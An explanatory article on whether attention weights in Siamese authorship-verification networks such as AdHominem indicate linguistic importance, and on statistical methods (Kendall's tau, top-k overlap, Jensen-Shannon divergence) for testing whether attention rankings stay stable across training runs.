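# Attention weights as indicators of linguistic importance in text-comparison networks, and how to test their stability

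## How text-comparison networks assign attention weights

Attention weights are numbers that set how much each word of a text counts when a neural network condenses the text into a summary. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples. In a network with attention, every word of a sentence gets a non-negative weight, the weights sum to 1, and the summary is the weighted average of the words' representations. Because each weight belongs to a word, researchers can easily print a text with the heavily weighted words in a dark colour. They have often presented such heatmaps as showing which words mattered for the network's output, and since 2019 they have argued about whether this interpretation is justified.

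The main example of a task in which a network compares two texts is authorship verification, which means deciding whether the same person wrote both. Forensic linguists do this by hand, comparing spelling, grammar, dialect and style, and Germany's Federal Criminal Police uses their comparisons to identify suspects. Authorship attribution is the related task of picking a text's author from a list of candidates. Verification needs no list, so it still works when the true author is not among the suspects, as Saedi and Dras (2019) note in *Siamese Networks for Large-Scale Author Identification*.

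Boenninghoff, Hessler and colleagues (2019) built a verification network called AdHominem in *Explainable Authorship Verification in Social Media via Attention-based Similarity Learning*. They thought neural methods could hope to stand up in court only if they also showed how they reached an answer, and they intended the attention weights to show this. Zeng and Nini (2026) still used AdHominem as one of their three neural baselines in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*.

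### The Siamese design

AdHominem is a Siamese network. It passes two texts through the same encoder (the part of a network that turns words into vectors, or lists of numbers) and compares the two vectors. Saedi and Dras trace the design to a 1994 system for checking handwritten signatures. The two branches share every parameter. Otherwise, the same text could get different vectors depending on which branch processed it, and the distance between two vectors would be meaningless. Training adjusts the shared parameters so that vectors for texts by the same author are close together and vectors for texts by different authors are far apart. Because the network learns to measure distance rather than to recognize particular authors, it can handle authors who never appeared in training.

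The design only loosely constrains how a whole text is reduced to one vector. *Similarity Learning for Authorship Verification in Social Media* (Boenninghoff, Nickel and colleagues, 2019) describes AdHominem's immediate predecessor, HRSN (hierarchical recurrent Siamese network). HRSN used a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a running vector at each step, and it kept only the vector from the last step. That vector is a usable summary, but no number in it corresponds to a particular word, so it could not be used to make a heatmap. AdHominem made heatmaps possible by replacing the last-step vector with a weighted average.

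### From characters to a distance

AdHominem builds its document vector in stages.

1. *Characters to words.* Every character has a vector of its own. A filter slides along the word, takes in a few adjacent characters at a time, and outputs a vector for each position; the network keeps the largest value in each coordinate. The result describes the word's spelling, so that prefixes, suffixes and misspellings leave a trace even when the word is missing from the vocabulary. The network joins this vector to a ready-made word embedding, a vector that reflects how people use the word in a large body of text.
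2. *Words to sentences.* A recurrent network of the LSTM type ("long short-term memory") passes over the sentence in both directions. At each word position it produces a hidden state, a vector which also carries information from the surrounding words. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and averages them into a sentence vector.
3. *Sentences to document.* A second bidirectional LSTM and a second attention layer, with parameters of their own, do the same to the sentence vectors and produce a document vector.
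4. *Document to features.* One further layer transforms the document vector into the final feature vector, $y$.

The other text goes through the same four stages. The network then computes the Euclidean distance between the two feature vectors, $d = \lVert y_1 - y_2 \rVert$, which is the straight-line distance in many-dimensional space.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) introduced the two tiers of attention in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* and used them to predict star ratings and sort questions by topic. They reasoned that documents consist of sentences and sentences of words, and that at both levels some parts carry more information than others. They also proposed that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision, an interpretation that later caused problems.

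### The attention formula

Take a sentence of $T$ words with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$. The attention layer performs three operations.

$$s_j = v \cdot \tanh(W h_j + b), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} e^{s_i}}, \qquad x = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_j h_j$$

The first operation gives each word a score $s_j$. The matrix $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $v$ are parameters that are learned in training and then stay the same for every text, and $\tanh$ maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The second operation, the softmax, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_j$. It exponentiates each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights sum to 1. The third operation is the weighted average, which gives the sentence vector $x$.

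As a toy example, suppose the sentence is "cuz it works", with two numbers in each hidden state. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, $b$ be zero, and $v = (2, -1)$.

| Word | Hidden state $h$ | $\tanh(h)$ | Score $s$ | $e^s$ | Weight $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuz | (0.9, −0.2) | (0.716, −0.197) | 1.630 | 5.104 | 0.816 |
| it | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.100, 0.462) | −0.263 | 0.769 | 0.123 |
| works | (−0.3, 0.4) | (−0.291, 0.380) | −0.963 | 0.382 | 0.061 |

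The exponentials add up to 6.255, so the weight on "cuz" is 5.104 / 6.255, or 0.816. The sentence vector is 0.816 × (0.9, −0.2) + 0.123 × (0.1, 0.5) + 0.061 × (−0.3, 0.4), or about (0.73, −0.08). It is close to the hidden state at "cuz", which has most of the weight.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them. The weights sum to 1, so one word can gain weight only if others lose it. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. The average weight is 0.33 in a three-word sentence and 0.05 in a twenty-word sentence, so a weight of 0.2 is low in the shorter sentence and high in the longer one. Each weight applies to a hidden state, not directly to a word. The 0.816 in the table is the weight of the vector at the position of "cuz", which in a real network would also contain some information about "it" and "works".

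The vector $v$ determines which words get more weight. Yang and colleagues call it a context vector and describe it as a fixed query, "what is the informative word", put to every position of every text. It starts out random, and training adjusts it along with the network's other parameters. If $v$ were all zeros, each word would score 0 and the weights would be uniform, so the network would simply average the words. They ran that version as a control, and learned weights beat it on all six of their data sets, by between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. These gains were small, and the network reached most of its accuracy without choosing among words.

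Even with a fixed query, a word's weight can vary because its hidden state depends on context. In the same study, the weight of "good" tended to be low in one-star restaurant reviews and rose with the rating, while "bad" followed the opposite pattern.

Boenninghoff and colleagues multiply each word's weight by the weight of its sentence to get one number per word for a whole document. If the sentence "cuz it works" had a weight of 0.25 within its review, the overall weight of "cuz" would be 0.816 × 0.25, or about 0.20. These products sum to 1 over the whole review, and AdHominem's heatmaps show them in red.

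### The decision rule

A distance is not yet a verdict. AdHominem uses two thresholds, a lower one at 1 and an upper one at 3. Training pushes the distance of same-author pairs below 1 and the distance of different-author pairs above 3, through a penalty that is zero once a pair is on the right side of its threshold and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall:

$$L = a \cdot \max(d - 1,\, 0)^2 + (1 - a) \cdot \max(3 - d,\, 0)^2$$

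Here $a$ is 1 for a same-author pair and 0 for a different-author pair. A pair at distance 1.66 adds 0.66² ≈ 0.44 to the loss if one person wrote both texts and 1.34² ≈ 1.80 if two people did. Pairs already on the correct side of their threshold add nothing, so training concentrates on the difficult pairs, which tend to be texts by one author on different topics and texts by different authors on the same topic.

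After training, the cut lies halfway, at 2. A smaller distance gives the output "same author", a larger one "different authors". The band between 1 and 3 keeps a use as a measure of confidence. The pair of reviews with which Boenninghoff and colleagues illustrate their heatmap comes out at 1.66, which is the correct answer and, by their own standard, an unreliable one. (Distances from different versions of AdHominem are not comparable. In the extension by Boenninghoff, Rupp and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Bayes Factor Scoring for Authorship Verification*, the formula squares the distance.)

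### The corpus and the error rates

For training and testing, Boenninghoff and colleagues compiled 9,052,606 Amazon reviews by 784,649 authors in 24 product categories, which stand in for topics. They kept reviews of 80 to 1,000 tokens (words, punctuation marks and other symbols), with a mean of 282. Although the reviews are not forensic texts, they are useful because they are numerous and full of slips and quirks of spelling, and because hardly any reviewer tries to disguise their style. The lack of disguise helps in training but limits how far the results apply to writers who try to disguise their style, such as a blackmailer.

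The team split the data by author, so that no one whose reviews were in the test set had writing in the training data. Test pairs fell into four equal groups according to whether author and topic matched, so guessing would be wrong half the time. Each round of training used about 335,000 pairs, which the team recombined after every round, and the test set held about 42,000. They trained and tested five times with different splits (five-fold cross-validation). Each complete training, with its own data split and random starting values, is a *run*.

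The table gives average error rates in percent. Imposters, AVEER and GLAD are older systems that count stylometric features, which are measurable traits of style that people chose in advance.

| Test pairs | Imposters | AVEER | GLAD | HRSN | AdHominem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.33 | 30.13 | 27.13 | 15.40 | 14.70 |
| Same author, same topic | 25.76 | 25.63 | 24.27 | 11.74 | 11.13 |
| Same author, different topics | 40.27 | 35.88 | 35.97 | 17.81 | 16.74 |
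| Different authors, same topic | 42.54 | 36.37 | 30.28 | 22.20 | 21.24 |
| Different authors, different topics | 24.87 | 22.64 | 18.02 | 9.85 | 9.68 |

The two Siamese networks make about half as many errors as the older systems. AdHominem, which uses attention, outperforms HRSN, which does not, by only 0.7 points. Attention alone can't be credited with even that difference, because AdHominem also added the character stage, the second reading direction and the final layer. The network's accuracy therefore does not come mainly from attention, whatever the weights' value as an explanation.

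The lower rows show that AdHominem wrongly pairs texts by two different authors 21.24% of the time when the texts are about the same sort of product, against 9.68% when their topics differ. Topic still affects the distance between texts, even though the training set was balanced to prevent this. A word may therefore get a high weight because of the topic, regardless of the author's style.

Confidence does track accuracy. On the 21.30% of test pairs that fell outside the band between the thresholds, AdHominem's error rate was 0.84%.

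These figures are modest by current standards, although the later benchmarks use different and longer texts. *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (Kirby, 2026) reports 98.4% accuracy on a 2021 collection of fan fiction for a network built on ModernBERT, a pretrained transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). A 2021 successor to AdHominem, which still uses an LSTM and attention, comes close, with an overall score of 0.955 against 0.979 for the ModernBERT network.

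### The other text never enters the weights

After training, the attention weights for one text do not depend on the text it is compared with. In the attention formula, the score $s_j$ depends on $W$, $b$ and $v$, which are fixed after training, and on the hidden state $h_j$. The hidden state depends on the words of its own sentence and on other fixed parameters. The sentence weights depend on the sentence vectors of the same document. Boenninghoff and colleagues write the whole computation up to the feature vector as one function applied to each document separately, $y_i = \mathcal{A}_\theta(\mathcal{D}_i)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The network first combines information from the two texts when it computes the distance between their feature vectors.

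So a review gets the same heatmap whether it is compared with another review by its author, a review by a stranger, or a copy of itself. Other texts influenced the weights only during training, when millions of comparisons shaped the parameters.

A word's effect on the decision, unlike its attention weight, depends on the other text. Suppose feature vectors have one coordinate, review A sits at 0, and deleting a certain word would move it to 0.5. If the other review is at 1, the deletion reduces the distance between them from 1 to 0.5, so the word counted against a match. If the other review is at −1, the deletion increases the distance from 1 to 1.5, so the word counted in favour of a match.

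The network computes each text's attention weights without using the other text, so the weights cannot show a match between words in the two texts. Even if "cuz" is dark red in both heatmaps, this does not show that the network matched one "cuz" with the other. A high weight can mean at most that words like this one, in contexts like this one, tended in training to be useful for telling authors apart. That is still worth knowing, and it resembles what a linguist means by a distinctive feature, but it does not explain why the network paired these two texts.

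### Networks that let one text steer the other

Other designs do put the second text into the weights. The simplest change is to add a term to the score:

$$s_j = v \cdot \tanh(W h_j + U q + b)$$

The vector $q$ summarises the other text and $U$ is another parameter matrix, so the query now changes with the partner text. In the toy sentence, suppose that $Uq$ is (2, 0) for some partner text. The scores become 2.185, 1.479 and 1.491, and the weights become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The weight of "Cuz" falls from 0.82 to 0.50, and "works" now has about the same weight as "it", although the sentence is unchanged. A heatmap from such a network therefore depends on both texts, unlike one from AdHominem, which depends only on the text it shows.

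Transformers can also process two texts separately or together. Kirby compares bi-encoders, which process each text on its own, with cross-encoders, which join both texts into one input so that attention runs between them. With inputs of equal length, the bi-encoders performed better for all five pretrained models tested. For BERT, test accuracy was 89.1% with the bi-encoder and 78.7% with the cross-encoder. The two groups also differed in their training objective, which Kirby set out to study, so the result does not show that attention across texts hurts performance. An earlier cross-encoder built for long inputs scored 0.960 overall on the same benchmark, slightly above AdHominem's successor. In Kirby's view, the computation saved by processing the texts separately outweighs any benefit of attention between them.

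Separate processing thus remained in use after 2019. Kirby's best network, however, has no summary weights like AdHominem's to visualise, because it takes the plain mean of the final hidden states, which gives every position the same weight. Its transformer layers use attention, but in each layer every position has its own weights over all the positions, so they do not provide a single number per word.

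### Three things that "important" can mean

People who point to a dark red word and call it important may be making any of three claims.

Attention weights are stable if the same words in a text rank highest after the network is retrained with a different data split and random seed. Researchers usually compare the rankings with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that ranges from −1 to 1. Because a review's weights do not depend on the text it is compared with, each review can be tested separately.

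Another is that the heatmap is *plausible*, meaning that people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was right and whether the interpretation is faithful. Only human judges can test plausibility. For authorship, these judges are linguists who compare the highlighted words with the features they would have picked themselves.

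A heatmap is *faithful* if it shows what drove the network's output, and this is the claim that matters in a courtroom. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) similarly defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Testing it requires removing or replacing a word, or overriding the weights, and then checking whether the output changes as expected from the heatmap. The test needs a pair of texts, because a single review gives no distance that could change. It is also indirect, because nobody can observe the "reasoning" itself. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, so measuring faithfulness remains an open problem.

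Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argue that whether attention explains anything depends on whether one is asking for plausibility or faithfulness. Their experiments also show that attention weights can be stable across training runs yet hardly affect performance. They trained a sentiment network on film-review sentences with several random seeds and found the attention weights surprisingly robust. Yet when they forced the weights to be uniform, the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.831 to 0.822.

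Heatmaps can also be faithful but unstable across runs, because faithfulness concerns a single trained network, while stability depends on the training procedure and the data. For example, one run of AdHominem might come to depend on misspellings and another on punctuation, with equal accuracy. Each heatmap could be perfectly faithful to its own network while the two disagreed about every review.

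An interpretation can just as easily be plausible without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a system with an extra component that learns from human-written reasons to write reasons for the model's decisions. Its output will sound right, but nothing ties it to how the model reached the decision. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case when the interpretation has legal consequences. A faithful heatmap can also look absurd. If AdHominem matched two reviews because both were about microwaves, a faithful heatmap would highlight "microwave", and a linguist would rightly reject that word as evidence of authorship.

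Boenninghoff and colleagues offered some evidence for each of three claims: a high Kendall's tau between runs, a linguistic reading of 100 comparisons, and a handful of word substitutions. Their phrase "linguistic importance" covers all three claims, but they justified it by the agreement between runs, arguing that different runs should agree if the weights were good indicators. The agreement is consistent with this, but weights that had nothing to do with the decision could agree just as well.

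## Testing whether attention rankings agree across training runs

Stability is the easiest of the three claims to test because it requires neither linguists nor changes to the network. Boenninghoff and colleagues reported "a high degree of correlation" between AdHominem's runs. How strongly such a correlation supports stability depends on seemingly minor choices, such as which texts the comparison includes and whether blank positions count as words.

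### The procedure

1. *Train several runs.* Keep the architecture and the training settings fixed, and change only the training data, the random seed, or both.
2. *Pick the texts.* Use texts that no run saw in training, and give every run the same ones, divided into the same tokens.
3. *Extract one weight per word.* In AdHominem this is the word's weight multiplied by the weight of its sentence.
4. *Rank the words* of each text by weight, separately for each run.
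5. *Correlate.* For each text and each pair of runs, compute a rank correlation, usually Kendall's tau.
6. *Report the distribution* of these correlations: the median, the spread and the worst cases, together with the lengths of the texts.

The ranking orders positions in the text rather than distinct words, so if "the" occurs five times in a review, it has five weights and five ranks. AdHominem's reviews can be tested one at a time. In a network where a text's weights also depend on the text it is compared with, every run must use the same partner text, or the rankings will differ for reasons unrelated to retraining.

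Step 3 is harder for a transformer, which has no single attention weight per word. *court of xai*, a code library for comparing attention with attributions, offers several ways to compute one. The simplest averages the weights over all layers and attention heads (the parallel sets of weights within a layer), then takes a maximum for each token. A stability result for a transformer therefore depends on both the network and the averaging method.

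### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Take any two words of the text. If both runs put the same one of them higher, the pair is concordant, and if the runs put them in opposite orders, it is discordant. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ words and no ties,

$$\text{Kendall's tau} = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the number of pairs. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and it averages 0 for random rankings.

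Suppose two runs weight the five words of "cuz this is soooo good" as follows.

| Word | Weight, run A | Rank | Weight, run B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuz | .35 | 1 | .30 | 2 |
| this | .20 | 3 | .15 | 3 |
| is | .05 | 5 | .10 | 4 |
| soooo | .30 | 2 | .40 | 1 |
| good | .10 | 4 | .05 | 5 |

Five words make ten pairs, and the two runs order eight of them the same way. The exceptions are "cuz" and "soooo", which swap places at the top, and "is" and "good", which swap places at the bottom. Kendall's tau is therefore (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Someone looking at the two heatmaps would probably call them the same, since "cuz" and "soooo" are the two darkest words in both.

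Ties need a correction. If run B had given "is" and "good" .075 each, that pair would be neither concordant nor discordant. The tie-corrected version, tau-b, shrinks the denominator accordingly:

$$\text{tau-b} = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_A)(P - T_B)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs, and $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the numbers of pairs tied in run A and in run B. With eight concordant pairs, one discordant pair and one tie in run B, tau-b is 7 / √(10 × 9), or 0.74. Without the correction for ties, it would be 0.70. Exact ties are rare among softmax weights at full precision, but rounding the weights for storage creates them, and they also occur at padding positions.

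### AdHominem's correlation analysis

Boenninghoff and colleagues chose one of their five cross-validation runs as the reference, which they also used for their linguistic reading of the heatmaps. For each text, they computed Kendall's tau between the overall weights in the reference run and those in each of the other four. They took the measure from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which used it to compare attention with gradients rather than different training runs.

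Boenninghoff and colleagues present the results as histograms and state that the correlation is significant at p ≤ 0.01 for every text. They give no mean, median or range, so readers can compare their "high degree of correlation" with a figure from another network only by estimating it from the bars. The p-values can't substitute for these statistics, because significance depends largely on the length of the text, as Jain and Wallace remark about their own correlations. Jain and Wallace printed a mean and a standard deviation for each data set beside their histograms, and the same two figures would have made the comparison possible for AdHominem.

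Boenninghoff and colleagues also do not mention random seeds, which texts they compared, or whether they left out padding. Each of these can change Kendall's tau, and padding can change it a great deal.

### Folds and seeds

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation changes the training data between runs, because researchers divide the authors into five groups and each run holds out a different group and trains on the other four. The random seed changes the starting values of the parameters, the order of the training examples and, in a network like AdHominem, possibly how reviews are paired. If Boenninghoff and colleagues let the seed vary between runs, as people usually do, their runs differed in both training data and seed.

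If training runs differ in both seed and fold, high agreement means that neither change can have mattered much. Low agreement leaves the cause unclear, and the two possible causes call for different conclusions. If a heatmap changes with the seed, it depends on an arbitrary number, and choosing the training texts more carefully will not fix it. A larger corpus might help if the heatmap changes with the fold, because it then depends on which authors happened to be in the training data.

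Training with three folds and three seeds makes it possible to separate the effect of the fold from the effect of the seed. This gives nine runs and 36 pairs of runs. Nine pairs share a fold and differ in seed, nine share a seed and differ in fold, and eighteen differ in both. Comparing the average correlation in the three groups shows how much each source contributes. It also helps to train one run twice with the same fold and seed. If the two copies do not agree perfectly, the software or hardware is adding randomness, which limits how well the other pairs can be expected to agree.

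Training runs on different folds share most of their data. With five author groups, the run that holds out group 1 trains on groups 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the run that holds out group 2 trains on groups 1, 3, 4 and 5. Three of the four training groups are the same, so the training sets overlap by 75%. AdHominem's split of about 80% training pairs, 10% development pairs and 10% test pairs fits this layout. Its runs also started from the same ready-made word embeddings. Agreement between such runs is evidence that the weights stay similar when a quarter of the training data is replaced, but it is weak evidence about a network trained on another corpus.

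A stricter test would divide the authors into five groups and train each run on only one group, so that no two runs share a review. AdHominem's corpus is large enough to try this. Each run would have a quarter of the data it had before, so a fall in agreement might partly reflect having less training data. A control run on an equally small sample with a different seed would show how much of the fall is due to the smaller sample.

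### A common set of texts

Cross-validation complicates this test because a review that one run holds out is training material for the other four. When the reference run is compared with another run on the reference run's test set, the reference network has never seen the author, but the other network has trained on the same text. Any review outside that set was in the training data of the reference run and at least three of the other four. Training on a text may make the runs' attention weights for it more or less similar. Either way, the correlation is measured under conditions that do not arise in a real case, where the disputed text is new to every network.

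The remedy is to set some authors aside before making the folds and compute all correlations on their reviews. Five thousand authors would be under 1% of AdHominem's corpus, so setting them aside would barely reduce the training data.

### All pairs of runs

Five runs form ten pairs, and AdHominem's analysis covers the four that include the reference run. Boenninghoff and colleagues chose these pairs because they wanted to know whether the heatmaps they had read were typical. But these four comparisons don't measure how well the other runs agree with each other. Suppose the reference ranking is a-b-c-d-e. A run that swaps the top two words has a Kendall's tau of 0.8 with it, and so does a run that swaps the bottom two, but the tau between those two runs is only 0.6. Conversely, an unusual reference run can make the whole procedure look unstable even when the other four runs agree closely.

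Once the runs exist, computing all ten values takes almost no extra work. The values are not independent, because each run is used in four of them, so any margin of error on their average has to account for the overlap.

### Padding and sentence length

Networks process sentences in batches of equal length, so AdHominem fills up short sentences with padding tokens. These tokens inflate the correlation if they stay in the ranking. Suppose the five-word example gains five padding positions, all tied at a weight below every real word in both runs. Each word then forms a concordant pair with each padding position, which adds 25 concordant pairs. The ten pairs of padding positions are tied in both runs, so tau-b leaves them out of the denominator. Tau-b rises from 0.6 to (33 − 2) / (45 − 10), or 0.89, although the runs agree about the words exactly as much as before. Other artificial tokens cause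 a milder version of this problem. AdHominem marks the end of a sentence with one token and a break within a long sentence with another. These tokens also raise the correlation if every run gives them similar ranks, so they belong in a separate calculation.

Multiplying word weights by sentence weights adds another source of agreement between runs, because words in short sentences have higher weights on average, whatever each run has learned. Suppose a review has a three-word sentence and a twenty-word sentence, each with a sentence weight of 0.5. The overall word weights average 0.167 in the short sentence and 0.025 in the long one. If every word in the short sentence outweighs every word in the long one in both runs, all 60 pairs with one word from each sentence are concordant. The review has 253 word pairs in total, so Kendall's tau would average 60/253, or about 0.24, even if the order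 within each sentence were random.

The heatmaps do look alike, but that agreement comes from the length of the sentences. So it is better to report separate correlations for the overall weights, the sentence weights alone, and the word weights within each sentence. If AdHominem's high agreement came mostly from the sentence weights, it would give little support to a claim about particular misspellings.

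### What Kendall's tau misses, and the alternatives

Kendall's tau counts every pair of tokens equally, and in a long text most pairs consist of tokens with low attention weights. An AdHominem review has 282 tokens on average, and therefore 39,621 pairs. Suppose the 56 highest-weighted tokens, the top 20%, stand out in the heatmap. Only 4% of the pairs lie wholly within that group, while 64% lie wholly outside it. Two runs could rank the top 56 tokens in opposite orders and still reach a Kendall's tau of 0.92 if they agreed on everything else. They could also agree completely about the top 56, order the remaining 226 at random, and score about 0.36.

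The table applies the common alternatives to the five-word example.

| Measure | Value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.6 | Whether disagreements are at the top or the bottom |
| Spearman's rho | 0.8 | Whether disagreements are at the top or the bottom |
| Kendall's W | 0.9 | Which run differs from the rest |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | Everything below the first word |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | The order of the top two, and everything below them |
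| Top-weighted Kendall's tau | 0.37 | Most disagreements low in the ranking |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.015 (0 means identical) | The order of words with similar weights |

The same two heatmaps can look identical under one measure and entirely different under another, so researchers should choose the measure before they see the results.

*Spearman's rho* is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (Lombardo, 2025) gives a general formula, due to Kendall, that covers both Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. Spearman's rho uses the size of the gap between two ranks, whereas Kendall's tau uses only its sign. A word that moves fifty places therefore counts more in Spearman's rho than fifty words that each move one place. The two coefficients are on different scales, and Spearman's rho is usually higher. For example,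 *Geometric Stability* (2026) compares rankings of 170 image-recognition models across three random seeds and finds a Kendall's tau of about 0.944 for every pair of seeds, with Spearman's rho at 0.993 or above. Those seeds control a random step in scoring the models, not their training. A Spearman's rho of 0.8 from one study and a Kendall's tau of 0.6 from another may describe the same amount of agreement, as they do in the table.

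*Kendall's W* summarises the agreement among any number of runs as a single value from 0 to 1. It equals $(1 + (m-1)\bar\rho)/m$, where $m$ is the number of runs and $\bar\rho$ is the average Spearman's rho over all pairs. Unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average for two runs and 0.2 for five, so the 0.9 in the table shows less agreement than it would if they scored 0. A single value for five runs also can't show whether four agree and one does not.

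*Top-k overlap* is the share of the $k$ highest-weighted words that two runs have in common. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, use it to check that a modified attention layer still highlights the same words as the ordinary one. This measure comes closest to what a person sees in a heatmap. There is also good reason to compare only the top words because, as Madhyastha and Jain (2019) point out in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, the other weights are mostly near zero. However, the result can depend heavily on $k$. In the example, the overlap jumps from none to complete when $k$ goes from 1 to 2. Reporting the overlap for several values of $k$, or for a fixed percentage of the text, reduces the risk that the result reflects a lucky choice.

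Madhyastha and Jain use the related Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of words in either top list that appear in both. If two top lists share half their words, the overlap is 0.5, but the Jaccard distance is 0.67.

*Top-weighted rank correlations* compare whole rankings but give more weight to the top places. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) introduced one because the standard Kendall's tau does not give more weight to disagreements between high-ranked items, and an earlier alternative assumed that there were no ties. In the version used for the table, each word's value is the sum of 1/rank over both runs, and each pair of words is weighted by the product of their values. Swapping the top two words in an otherwise identical five-word ranking gives 0.42, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.95. The standard Kendall's tau is 0.8 in both cases.

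Lombardo recommends adding the values for a word's ranks in the two runs rather than multiplying them. With multiplication, a word ranked first in one run and 200th in the other counts half as much as a word ranked tenth in both, so the most striking disagreement in the text has little effect on the score. He also shows that scores for random rankings no longer average 0 when ranks have unequal weights, so a top-weighted score of 0.37 cannot be interpreted like an unweighted 0.37.

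*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares the weights themselves rather than their order. For weights $\alpha_j$ in one run and $\beta_j$ in the other, with $m_j = (\alpha_j + \beta_j)/2$ as their average,

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \alpha_j \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \beta_j \ln\frac{\beta_j}{m_j}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical weights and at most ln 2 (0.693). Words with tiny weights barely affect it, which suits long texts. But it can disagree with a rank correlation in either direction. The weights (.50, .30, .20) and (.90, .07, .03) rank three words in the same order, so Kendall's tau is 1, yet the divergence is 0.10, about seven times that of the five-word example. If five words all have weights between .19 and .21, reversing their order gives a tau of −1 but a divergence of only about 0.0006. The divergence is the better measure in that case,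 because no one could see the reversal in a heatmap.

Madhyastha and Jain measure relative entropy, which has no upper limit and whose value depends on which run comes first in the formula. Jensen-Shannon divergence is built from relative entropy, but it has an upper limit and gives the same value in either order.

For a claim about heatmaps, I would not rely on Kendall's tau alone.

Top-k overlap better indicates whether a linguist would pick out the same words from two runs, and Jensen-Shannon divergence shows whether a change in ranking reflects a noticeable difference in attention weights.

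### What retraining with new seeds has shown

The most direct evidence comes from networks that classify single texts, and most of it dates from 2019. Madhyastha and Jain trained convolutional and LSTM networks with attention ten times each, changing only the random seed, on tasks such as judging film reviews and finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital records. They report that, on average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. If this figure is a Jaccard distance, the only overlap measure they define, two runs still shared 57–75% of their top words. Accuracy varied far less. On long film reviews, for example, the convolutional network averaged 89.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points.

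Attributions from gradients varied in much the same way, as did those from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. This suggests that the instability isn't peculiar to attention, and that the runs may have learned to rely on different words. Madhyastha and Jain also reduced the instability by averaging the network's parameters over the course of training. In one of their comparisons, this lowered the relative entropy between attention weights by about 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

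The amount of instability depends heavily on the task. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight-seed test, the weights were robust on single sentences from film reviews but fairly arbitrary on hospital records of patients without a diabetes diagnosis. Madhyastha and Jain also found that the weights were among the most stable on the film-review sentences and among the least stable on the diabetes records. The sentences average 19 tokens and the records 1,858, so length may explain part of the difference, though the tasks differ in many other ways. AdHominem's reviews are between the two in length, and neither result can replace a test on them.

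Hu and colleagues, by contrast, judged attention unstable on the same film-review sentences. They retrained a simpler recurrent network with different seeds and found that the Jensen-Shannon divergences had a long tail of high values. They cite Wiegreffe and Pinter as having shown that attention is unstable, but omit the film-review result. The difference in encoders may partly explain the conflict, but both teams also judged stability from the shape of a plot, without saying beforehand how much divergence would be too much.

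*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), a more recent paper on images, treats variation between seeds as a known fact and attributes it to the shuffling of the data and the starting values of the parameters. Even so, its correlations over a whole data set stayed stable when the networks were retrained with several seeds. Similarly, AdHominem's list of the tokens that most often rank in a review's top five might be much the same in every run even if the rankings for many individual reviews differed. A forensic report would concern one particular review, so the correlations have to be computed text by text, and the texts with the lowest values matter as much as the average.

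## Judging whether the agreement is high enough to mean anything

Kendall's tau between two runs means little without a baseline. A value of 0.5 could reflect real agreement about which words identify an author, or it could be what two untrained networks would score on the same reviews. Boenninghoff and colleagues tested only whether their correlations differed significantly from zero, and in a long text even slight agreement does.

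### Significance and text length

A significance test measures how often two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well by luck. If there are no ties and every order of the $n$ words is equally likely, Kendall's tau averages 0 and has a variance of

$$\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

For a review of 282 words, the average length in AdHominem's corpus, the variance is 1,138 / 713,178, or 0.0016, and the standard deviation is 0.040. A two-sided test at p = 0.01 requires an absolute value of at least 0.10, which is 2.58 standard deviations. The threshold is lower for longer texts.

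| Words in the text | Lowest significant Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.42 | 71% |
| 80 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 282 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 53% |

A significant correlation in every text therefore means only that Kendall's tau was at least about 0.20 in AdHominem's shortest reviews and 0.05 in the longest. In a review of 1,000 words, two runs could rank 47% of word pairs in opposite orders and the correlation would still be significant.

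In very short texts the test is too strict to be useful. The two runs that ranked the words in "cuz this is soooo good" had a Kendall's tau of 0.6 and nearly identical heatmaps, but 28 of the 120 possible orders of five words give a tau at least as extreme, so p is 0.23. Even a perfect match would give a p-value of 0.017, which is not significant at the 0.01 level.

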